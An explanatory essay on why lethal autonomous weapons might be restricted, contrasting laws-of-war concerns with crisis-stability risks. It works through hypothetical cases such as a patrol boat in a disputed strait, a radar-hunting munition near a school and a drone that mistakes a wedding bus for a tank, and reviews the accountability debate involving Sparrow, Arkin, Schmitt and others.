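# Why Restrict Lethal Autonomous Weapons: The Laws of War and Crisis Stability

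## Autonomous weapons and two reasons to restrict them

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It can be a drone, a boat, a missile or a gun on a ship's deck. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, but have not agreed on a binding rule. At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, the Turkish news channel Anews reported.

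People who want to restrict autonomous weapons have two different worries. The first is that a machine may not be able to tell a civilian from a fighter, and nobody can put it on trial when it kills the wrong person. The second is that weapons that react in fractions of a second could turn a tense standoff into shooting before any government has decided to shoot. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer describe both worries in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) and complain that the second has received far less systematic attention. A weapon can be alarming in one of these ways and nearly harmless in the other, so a rule that deals with one worry may not deal with the other.

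### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, revised in January 2023. The revised version describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" means attack). The 2012 text had "human operator", but Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) treats the definition as essentially the same because the newer directive defines an operator as a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, refers to autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The two wordings mean much the same thing, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this shared position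 the standard view.

Neither wording mentions artificial intelligence, and both are broad. Lundgren and Wood count missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines as autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies too, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2026, the CCW's expert group agreed on a somewhat narrower definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds that the system must be able to attack in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that this excludes much. A system that shoots only at objects may still qualify, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

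Some governments have preferred a much stricter definition. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to call a system "autonomous" only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. Other strict definitions require the weapon to be able to change its own programming in the field. Lundgren and Wood object that no state could properly test such a weapon before using it, so it would be illegal by definition and the case for a ban would follow from the definition alone. The wide definition at least leaves that case open to debate.

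Several related categories are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a person has selected. The usual example is a fire-and-forget missile, which steers itself to the target aircraft the pilot has picked. The phrase "specific target groups" is ambiguous, though. *Just Security* gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones search for them one by one. It is unclear whether the commander selected those targets.

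A person watches a supervised autonomous weapon and can stop it. The weapon is still autonomous because it attacks unless the person intervenes, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon needs the person's decision first. The same machine can be either. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to fly an entire mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. In *Just Security*'s reading, this operating procedure makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

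Decision-support systems propose targets or actions to people but do not themselves attack. The Pentagon relies on this distinction. In a statement quoted in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an official said that the department's AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets". But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and decides what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, which Bloomberg saw. Such systems would be supervised autonomous weapons if the actions were attacks.

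Older defences shoot down incoming missiles and mortar shells, often when a crew has no time to react. Altmann and Sauer call these systems *automatic*. They are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at objects, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Altmann and Sauer are worried about autonomous weapons that would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and attack vehicles, buildings or people. They acknowledge a considerable grey area between the two, since some defences can already fire back at the source of an attack.

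Many of these defences are autonomous weapons under the US definition. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. It exempts supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vessels from sudden or massed attack, provided the systems fire only at objects. The 2012 version had a similar limit: it allowed such defences "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

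The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The directive's wording may change soon. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but no new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the *Washington Post*.

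### Rules for fighting a war and rules for starting one

The laws of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, govern how force may be used during an armed conflict. Three of these rules are central to this debate. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, such as a tank or an ammunition depot. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks even on those targets if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, a commander may not destroy an apartment block full of residents to kill one sentry on its roof. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel an attack that proves unlawful.

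These rules apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war. The UN Charter of 1945 separately governs whether a state may use force at all. It forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with Security Council authorisation. An invader can therefore break the Charter while obeying the laws of war in every attack, and a country that is lawfully defending itself can still commit war crimes.

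Neither the laws of war nor the UN Charter covers well the danger of a crisis getting out of hand. Suppose a state stations very fast autonomous weapons next to a rival's fleet but attacks nobody. If the weapons later open fire and hit only warships, they have hit targets that the laws of war permit. The Charter prohibits an unprovoked attack, but it has no rule on how much time a weapon must leave a government to find out what is happening.

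### Crisis stability and unwanted escalation

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first or in haste. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Altmann and Sauer take their definition from a 1985 text by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. The office defined crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of the two sides' forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". It considered a weapon destabilising if it added strong incentives to launch a nuclear attack, especially "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information".

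The Cold War example is the missile that carries several separately aimed warheads. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so both sides knew that whoever fired first stood to gain. The definition concerns nuclear forces, but Altmann and Sauer find the same aim in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose members committed to eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack".

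The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished crisis stability from arms-race stability, which is about what happens over years. In an arms race, one side's deployment leads the other to respond, which leads the first to deploy still more. The two problems often make each other worse. Missiles with several warheads, for example, came out of an arms race and then made crises more dangerous. But a weapon can also worsen one problem while easing the other. Missile submarines added to the Cold War build-up, but they also lowered the value of striking first because an enemy could not count on finding them all. Altmann and Sauer claim both that autonomous weapons will set off an arms race and that they will make a crisis more dangerous, and each claim needs its own evidence.

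Escalation means crossing from peace into war or, within a war, moving to a higher level of violence. Governments sometimes choose to escalate, but escalation can also be accidental or inadvertent. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction, or software that misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket's flame and opens fire. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect on the adversary nobody foresaw. For example, an admiral might move armed drones forward to protect a convoy, leading the other side to conclude that an attack is coming.

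Better sensors and more testing should make the accident less likely, but they do little about the case of the admiral, whose drones all worked perfectly. Autonomous weapons also produce cases in between. If a weapon fires exactly as programmed but in a situation its commander never pictured, the commander intended the deployment but not the shot.

### Two invented weapons and a test

Consider two weapons that do not exist.

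Weapon A is an autonomous patrol boat. Its owner has placed it in a disputed strait during a standoff with a neighbour, but the two are not yet at war. It can attack only warships, and no civilians are nearby. Weapon B is a small munition that flies through a besieged city and hunts people, in a war already under way.

Critics have little basis for objecting to A under the laws of war. A warship is about as clear a military objective as there is, and with no civilians around, there is no civilian harm to weigh. On the usual legal view, the laws of war begin to apply when states start shooting at each other, so A's first shot would both bring them into force and comply with them. The objection to A is that this shot could start a war that neither government chose.

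B raises nearly the opposite concern. The war has already started, so one more munition will probably not change anyone's decision about whether to strike first. The danger is to a man carrying a pipe that looks like a mortar tube from above, or to a family on the other side of the wall.

The two grounds differ in whether the objection would remain if the weapon obeyed the laws of war perfectly. If engineers achieved this for both weapons, B would kill only people it may lawfully kill, never with excessive harm to civilians, and would break off whenever it should. Most of the case against B would disappear, including the complaint that nobody would answer for its unlawful killings, because there would be none. The case against A would be unchanged, because its target was lawful all along.

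This affects the best-known argument for autonomous weapons. As Altmann and Sauer report it, machines feel no fear or stress and have no instinct to save themselves, so they might show more restraint than soldiers and distinguish better between civilians and combatants. If that were true, it would be a strong reply to the critics of B. It would help with A only in that a boat with nobody aboard can wait until someone shoots at it without risking a crew. It is much less certain whether a navy would program it to wait, knowing that it might lose the boat.

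The distinction between the two reasons also matters for diplomacy. In November 2026, governments gave their experts a mandate for an instrument on applying international humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, "alongside other possible measures". That mandate was written mainly to address concerns about the laws of war rather than crisis stability.

Some critics hold that letting an algorithm decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however lawful the target. They could say this about the sailors on the ship that A attacks, so their objection passes the test even though it doesn't belong on A's side. A second test is whether an objection would remain if the weapon could never start or widen a war. The dignity objection would remain, unlike the worry about crises, so it belongs with the concerns about how people are killed.

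Real weapons don't divide between the two grounds as neatly as A and B. A weapon like A could endanger civilians, since ferries use most straits, and a munition like B could widen a war if it killed the soldiers of a country that had stayed out of it. Some concerns also fall under both grounds whatever the weapon, most clearly unpredictability. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when, or where. The Red Cross warns that this makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. A commander cannot weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing where the attack will happen. Altmann and Sauer are more concerned with what happens when two rival swarms meet, since the two sides cannot test that encounter in advance. B's user needs to know how B will behave in a crowded street. A's owner needs to know how A will behave in a strait,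 and also how the neighbour's boats will respond to it, which testing at home cannot reveal.

Another shared concern is that the technology will spread. Autonomy depends largely on software, which is easy to copy or steal. Altmann and Sauer expect that minor powers, and perhaps armed groups, will be able to get crude autonomous weapons. They may care less about civilians, and they would add more armed parties to any crisis.

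Both camps also want people to keep a role in the decision, which many states call meaningful human control, but for different reasons. Those concerned with the laws of war want a person to judge whether a target is lawful, while those concerned with crisis stability want a person to hesitate, doubt the alarm and call a superior. A sailor who takes two seconds to confirm, correctly, that the ship ahead is an enemy warship has checked that the target is lawful but has not slowed the crisis.

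## The legal argument that attacks need human judgement

The best-known argument against autonomous weapons is that machines cannot obey the laws of war. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made this argument in support of a ban, on the grounds that the rules often require human judgement. Three months later Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, published a reply, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), which called a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". The two sides disagree about both what machines can do and what the rules demand of whoever decides to attack.

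### What the three rules demand

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. This may be fairly simple in a large tank battle. But in many recent wars, as Klare (2019) notes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, fighters have armed ordinary pickup trucks and covered them with tarpaulins. The attacker can then tell very little from the type of vehicle and has to go by what people are doing.

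Whether someone may lawfully be attacked can also change with their conduct or condition. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting becomes one for as long as that lasts. The Red Cross's 2009 guidelines on direct participation set three tests, which Asaro (2012) goes through in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step. And its purpose must be to support one party to the conflict against another.

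Suppose two villagers fire rifles from behind the same wall, one at an army patrol and the other at looters breaking into her house. The villagers look alike on a drone's camera, but only the one firing at the patrol is a lawful target. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, concludes that applying these tests means interpreting a whole situation, including people's motives and the local culture. He contrasts this with chess, whose rules need no interpretation.

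Proportionality is harder still, because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Lawyers therefore ask whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey (2012), a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, splits the task into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to limit the damage by picking a suitable bomb and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If 200 children were in a school near the target, the software might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50. The hard problem is to decide whether the target is worth the deaths of those 50 children, which the software would not do. Sharkey thinks only an accountable human commander should make that decision.

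Schmitt is somewhat more hopeful. In passages that Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) quotes, he has no doubt that software could estimate the likelihood of harm to civilians. He thinks software that makes robust assessments of military advantage is possible in theory but unlikely soon, because the value of a target always depends on context.

The rule of precautions applies both before and during an attack. The attacker must cancel an attack that proves unlawful, so someone must be able to notice when the facts change.

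This rule can also support the use of machines. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross, suggested in a 2011 speech that remote-controlled weapons or robots might sometimes make greater precautions feasible. Their users are at a safe distance and often have time to choose the target and when to attack. Asaro, who quotes the speech, warns against taking this as an argument for letting the machine decide.

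### A radar beside a school

Sharkey uses the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, to illustrate the problem. When it detects a radar signal, it checks a database to determine whether the radar is friendly and, if not, dives at the radar. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

Suppose a commander launches a munition of this kind at nine in the morning to destroy a vehicle whose radar guides anti-aircraft missiles. She knows only that the vehicle is somewhere in an area 20 kilometres across, which her map shows as mostly farmland. At ten the vehicle's crew switches on the radar. The munition detects the signal and dives at the vehicle, which is now beside a school where children are in class.

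The attack doesn't violate distinction, since the vehicle is a military objective wherever it parks. It is harder to say who judged proportionality. At nine, the commander compared the value of the radar with the risk to a few farm workers, but her comparison did not include the children.

Schmitt suggested that commanders could also make the judgement in advance, by setting in the software how much civilian harm each type of target would justify, with one value for a tank and another for a military base. Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, calls this an oversimplification, because the duty to judge proportionality continues throughout the attack. Destroying the radar may have been very important at nine, when the commander was about to send aircraft past it. If she cancelled the flight at half past nine, destroying it became much less important,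 but the software would still allow the same amount of civilian harm.

The munition's data was the most recent, but it was only a radar signal, which the munition compared with a database. So nobody ever weighed the risk to those children against the military value of destroying that radar.

Defenders can reply that every long-range weapon leaves a gap between decision and impact. A cruise missile can fly for an hour, and a school bus may stop beside the target before it lands. But someone who fires a cruise missile at a building can find out beforehand what is next door. The commander in the example chose a kind of object and a large area, so she could not know which school, if any, would be near a strike.

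She could have reduced the risk by having the munition programmed to break off within 300 metres of any school on its map. That restriction would have saved these children without any judgement of proportionality, because it is stricter than the law requires. It would not protect pupils whose school had moved into a warehouse the week before. She could also have limited the search to ten minutes over a few fields that her own drones were watching, so that what she knew at launch would probably still be true at impact.

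Or she could have kept a video link and the power to abort. Amoroso would then hardly call the weapon autonomous, although under the US definition it would be a supervised autonomous weapon. He adds that a munition making the assessment itself would need software far more sophisticated than Schmitt's preset values.

### Whether machines can comply, now or ever

People often confuse three claims about these rules, which need different evidence. The first is that machines cannot comply with them now, the second is that machines can never comply, and the third is that the law requires a human decision however well a machine performs.

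Whether a machine can now comply with the laws of war depends on the weapon and where it is used. Sharkey argued in 2012 that robots lacked three things they needed for distinction. Their sensors could detect that something was a human but not much else. Programmers had no definition of a civilian they could code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lacked the common sense to use what their sensors detected.

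The complaint about sensors is now the most dated. Sharkey thought limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years, but software that picks out people and vehicles in video is already common. Recognition can still fail in odd ways. Klare mentions an experiment in which an image classifier repeatedly labelled a turtle as a rifle. Better cameras also do little to protect the villager who is shooting at looters, because her case depends on why she is shooting.

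Schmitt distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that someone uses unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is lawful although a soldier can murder a civilian with it. Schmitt expected most autonomous weapons to be lawful in themselves, like the rifle, and wanted lawyers to assess them case by case. He also argued that if these weapons really cannot meet the legal standards, as his opponents claimed, they are already unlawful and no new treaty is needed. A treaty might still help, because governments disagree about which weapons fail those standards.

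A more recent defence, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction. The rule forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to carry out attacks that are indiscriminate in nature, so a weapon that sometimes hits a civilian by mistake doesn't automatically break it, just as a soldier's honest mistake doesn't. This argument has some force against anyone who demands perfect recognition, but it doesn't help in the radar example, where the target was lawful and the problem was the school.

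The article also argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how militaries are developing and using them. But the broad definition is the standard one. The objection is fairer when critics treat a munition that searches a city for people to attack as typical of all autonomous weapons.

The claim that machines can never comply with the laws of war is harder to defend, and its supporters have become more careful about it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant requires a soldier to understand the intentions behind a person's actions, "something a robot could not do". By 2016 it was arguing that machines would "likely be unable to comply reliably" and that it was unwise to assume otherwise. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, but he conceded in a footnote that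 he could not rule out a surprise.

Anderson and Waxman (2017), two American legal scholars who oppose a ban, proposed a test for when the objection would no longer apply. As Amoroso describes it, a machine would pass if an objective observer could not tell it from a human solely by how well it complied with the laws of war. Amoroso accepts that a machine might pass one day, though in 2017 he thought that day was very distant. He also points out that even a machine as good as a human would sometimes break the rules, which leaves open who would be responsible.

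The test is also hard to apply to proportionality. An observer can check whether a machine spared a surrendering soldier, but officers themselves disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, so there is no agreed answer against which to score the machine. Compliance is therefore hard to prove, though it may still be possible. A permanent ban based on the prediction that software will never comply would lose its basis if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

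### Arkin and the frightened soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines could do better than soldiers. He starts from how badly people behave in war, and in a printed debate about a ban he called the present level of innocent civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". A robot with no instinct to save itself can take risks that no commander would ask of a soldier, such as approaching a suspicious car and waiting to be shot at.

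According to Asaro, Arkin planned to make such a robot obey the law by writing the laws of war into its software as constraints, along with the orders for the mission. A component called an "ethical governor" would check each action and block any that the constraints prohibited. In *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant*, Arkin (2016) argues that there could be a moral imperative to use such robots if they reduced civilian deaths. He compares this to an argument Human Rights Watch has made for using precision-guided munitions in cities.

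His claims about existing technology are more modest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) acknowledges that it "remains to be seen" how far robots can follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do. He warns against deploying them hastily, and would limit their use to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states. He concluded in a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, that calling for a ban was premature.

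Sharkey objected that the governor had no sensors of its own and relied on information from systems that other people had yet to develop. It could block an attack on a civilian only if something else had already identified the person as a civilian, and making that identification was the original problem. He also disliked Arkin's description of robots as "ethical" or "humane". He imagines a care-home owner who turns down the heating to save money, until the law forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The residents are better off, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision when they had it installed.

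This last objection is partly about words. If the governor did save lives, it would matter little to the survivors whether the robot deserved to be called humane. Arkin's argument has a more serious problem. Much of the advantage he describes comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and a remote-controlled robot does that too. Its operator can wait just as calmly for the other side to shoot first, and can still interpret what the people in the car are doing. Arkin therefore also needs to show that software would decide better than this operator. That could be true in some settings, because operators get tired and angry and an enemy can jam their link to the robot, but the comparison with a frightened soldier at a roadblock doesn't establish it.

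Scholars still disagree about which comparison between humans and machines is fair. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that accounts of autonomous weapons as more humane too often rest on an abstract and idealised picture. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller (2025) defends the weapons against critics who call him too optimistic about technology. He lists five matters in dispute, including the comparison between humans and machines and the nature of the laws of war, and doubts that he and his critics will ever agree.

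### Whether the law requires a human decision

Some critics would object even to a machine that made attack decisions better than any soldier. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He argues that the law already contains an answer, because it was written for human beings and requires them to deliberate about the lives that would be lost rather than carry out a specific calculation. If so, a machine that reached the right result would not have fulfilled the duty, just as a judge who decided cases by tossing a coin would not have done her job even if her rulings happened to be correct.

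O'Connell goes further in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023) and considers these weapons already unlawful, partly because nobody can predict what a learning system will do. A system programmed to target members of the Islamic State might learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, since the Iranian government also calls them terrorists and puts them under surveillance. This is a strong objection to a weapon that changes its own targeting rules after launch, but most definitions of an autonomous weapon don't require that ability. A munition that dives at radar signals from a fixed list, for example, doesn't have it.

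Her other legal reason is that commanders must oversee battlefield operations or face criminal liability. The customary rule she cites holds commanders responsible for war crimes by subordinates if they knew, or had reason to know, and failed to act. That is a duty to supervise people, and it leaves open how closely a commander must watch a weapon. O'Connell would require four things, which she takes from guidelines by Sharkey:

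- full awareness of the context of a specific attack
- the ability to perceive unexpected changes
- the power to suspend or abort the attack
- time to deliberate on its significance

She says requiring this level of human involvement amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. The commander in the radar example had none of the four when the munition dived.

There is good reason to doubt that existing law requires human judgement in attacks. The people who wrote these treaties assumed that humans would make the decisions because nothing else could, but that assumption did not prohibit machines from making them. Campaigners have sometimes acknowledged this. Asaro and Sharkey co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which opposes autonomous weapons. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* recalls an earlier statement that a human being must make any decision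 to use violence. The group did not claim that any body of law could prove this belief true: "We declared a new principle." Asaro wants a treaty to spell out the requirement that he finds implicit in the law. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, thinks the crucial question is how best to regulate the use of these weapons, not whether to prohibit them as unlawful in themselves.

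The Red Cross takes a position between these. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), it holds that humans must keep control over weapons to ensure compliance with international law and to satisfy ethical concerns. In the legal argument, human control is a means of obeying the other rules, so the argument's strength would depend on how well machines could obey those rules without human control.

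Both sides accept that a person makes some decision, since a person activates the weapon. They disagree about what counts as an attack. If the attack in the radar example began at nine and lasted until the munition hit something, the commander made the decision the law requires, though she may have made it badly. If the attack was the dive at ten, no person decided on it. Human Rights Watch holds that deciding to deploy an autonomous weapon is not the same as deciding to attack, and that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the strike.

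The law does not clearly settle whether a person must approve every strike. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that whoever launches the weapon must know enough about the area, the time and the likely targets to judge the strikes that could follow. On that view, the hour-long search over 20 kilometres was unlawful unless the commander had good reason to expect no civilians near the vehicle, while a ten-minute search over fields under observation could be lawful.

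### Attacks with no civilians nearby

All of this matters much less when there are no civilians to protect. Schmitt and other opponents of a ban argue that critics wrongly assume there are civilians on every battlefield. Amoroso, who supports a ban, agrees that distinction and proportionality would not prevent an autonomous attack on a battleship on the high seas. Opponents of a ban also cite isolated targets in deserts, robotic submarines and the interception of rockets. Even the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who considers autonomous weapons unethical on other grounds, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for them in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

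Human Rights Watch replies that armies rarely limit a weapon to situations in which it is harmless to civilians. Supporters of cluster munitions used to argue that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Armies then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The argument is reasonable for a small munition that soldiers can carry from a desert into a city, but less convincing for a torpedo or a rocket interceptor on a fixed mount.

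Amoroso also raises an objection that applies even on the high seas. An attacker may not kill enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and such people can be present in any battle. A machine that can identify a warship may not detect that its crew has surrendered. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that bomber crews at high altitude cannot see this either, and that the law does not prohibit high-altitude bombing as such. Amoroso accepts this but says a court could at least try a pilot who attacked defenceless people.

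This objection would apply to Weapon A, the patrol boat in the disputed strait, later in a battle, when a damaged ship might try to surrender. But when it fires its first shot, there has been no fighting, so nobody on the other ship is wounded or trying to surrender. A human officer reviewing that shot under the three rules would have no reason to forbid it.

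## The argument from accountability and human dignity

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons broke the laws of war no more often than soldiers do. A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner, but there may be nobody to try when an autonomous weapon kills someone it should have spared. Critics call this the accountability gap. Many of them also believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, because this violates the victim's dignity.

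### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), gave the best-known version of the accountability argument. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by very advanced software, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try. His argument runs roughly as follows:

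1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it wrongly causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent the weapon cannot fairly answer for it either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for killings in war, partly as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also argues that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them, which would give armies less reason to restrain themselves.

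Sparrow allows for exceptions, because accidents happen in war and sometimes nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, such as anti-personnel mines, so it matters how often an autonomous weapon would do this. If most of its wrongful killings were the fault of a careless programmer or a reckless officer, it would meet his demand about as well as an ordinary bomb does.

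### Programmer, commander and machine

In a more ordinary case, an army has a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them without further approval. In two years of testing, it never attacked a civilian vehicle. A colonel sends it over a desert road where her scouts have seen only enemy armour for a week. That afternoon, a bus full of wedding guests takes the road to avoid a flood. The bus has steel water tanks on its roof, and in the low sun the drone's software classifies the bus as a tank. The drone attacks and kills everyone on board. Nobody foresaw this error, and reasonable testing would not have revealed it.

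Sparrow thinks programmers can fairly be blamed only if they were negligent, and these were not. If they had warned the army about a known weakness, the army would have taken on the responsibility by using the drone anyway. He adds that a machine that learns from experience may make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. But the drone's programmers are blameless simply because they were careful, as careful engineers would be if the fuse failed on an ordinary missile they had built.

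The claim about the commander is more doubtful. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she answers for the decision to fire. Sparrow concedes that an officer who uses an autonomous weapon may be responsible in the same way if autonomy only means that the weapon is hard to predict. He thinks this reasoning fails for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer would be answering for choices she did not control.

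Sparrow has in mind machines with something like their own beliefs and desires, which they revise as they learn. The standard definition of an autonomous weapon covers much simpler devices, and he accepts that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. The colonel did not choose the bus, just as a gunner doesn't choose the house that a stray shell hits. For weapons like her drone, there is little reason to doubt that a commander can answer for the decision to deploy.

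Sparrow compares more advanced machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. An adult who gives weapons to someone unfit to use them is responsible for the result, and they think the same is true of robots. This is a good reply when a commander sends out a machine she has no reason to trust. But in the bus case the colonel had good reason to trust the drone, so the reply doesn't establish who is to blame.

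Few people dispute that today's machines cannot be blamed. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it, but argues that these would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that people would regret if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as troubling as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

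Sparrow also notes that requiring human approval does not fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot may fire because a computer has labelled an aircraft as hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how responsible the pilot is, even though the weapon is only semi-autonomous.

### What criminal law requires

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof examines whether a court could convict anyone in a case like this. A programmer who intentionally makes a weapon attack civilians commits a war crime, and so does a commander who recklessly sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a city. The bus case is harder because nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

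War crimes generally require intent or recklessness. The Red Cross's commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary negligence is not enough, although an army can discipline soldiers for it. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court usually requires more than recklessness. The accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The colonel knew that any weapon can fail, but if that made her reckless, every officer who orders artillery fire would be reckless too.

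Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes between causing a death and being legally responsible for it. The colonel helped cause the deaths by launching the drone, but a conviction also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are harder to prove when the machine is unpredictable. In civil law, unpredictability may count against the user instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about commercial software, argues that a user needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. On this view, an unpredictable system's mistakes are part of the foreseeable risk. That could help the families claim damages, but it would not show that the colonel committed a crime.

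Another route to accountability is command responsibility, the rule O'Connell cites, which holds superiors responsible for war crimes by their subordinates. It requires that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it.

Autonomy makes almost every part of this rule hard to apply. The drone cannot act wilfully, so it has committed no crime that the colonel could have prevented. She cannot punish the drone. She could have stopped the attack only if she had been watching and had enough time, and a drone may react faster than she can. To show that a commander had reason to know, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Two years of successful tests gave the colonel no such information.

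If she read the investigators' report on the first accident and then sent the same drone over another road that buses use, a prosecutor could then argue that she was reckless. The accountability gap is therefore widest the first time a weapon fails in a particular way. The gap may last for some time, because new software can fail in new ways and the war may end before anyone finds the cause.

Crootof doubts that meaningful human control would solve the accountability problem, though many people hope it would by ensuring that someone is always in charge. A well-trained operator could make an informed decision about a well-tested weapon, and the weapon could still do something terrible. A court could not convict her, even though it would know she was in control.

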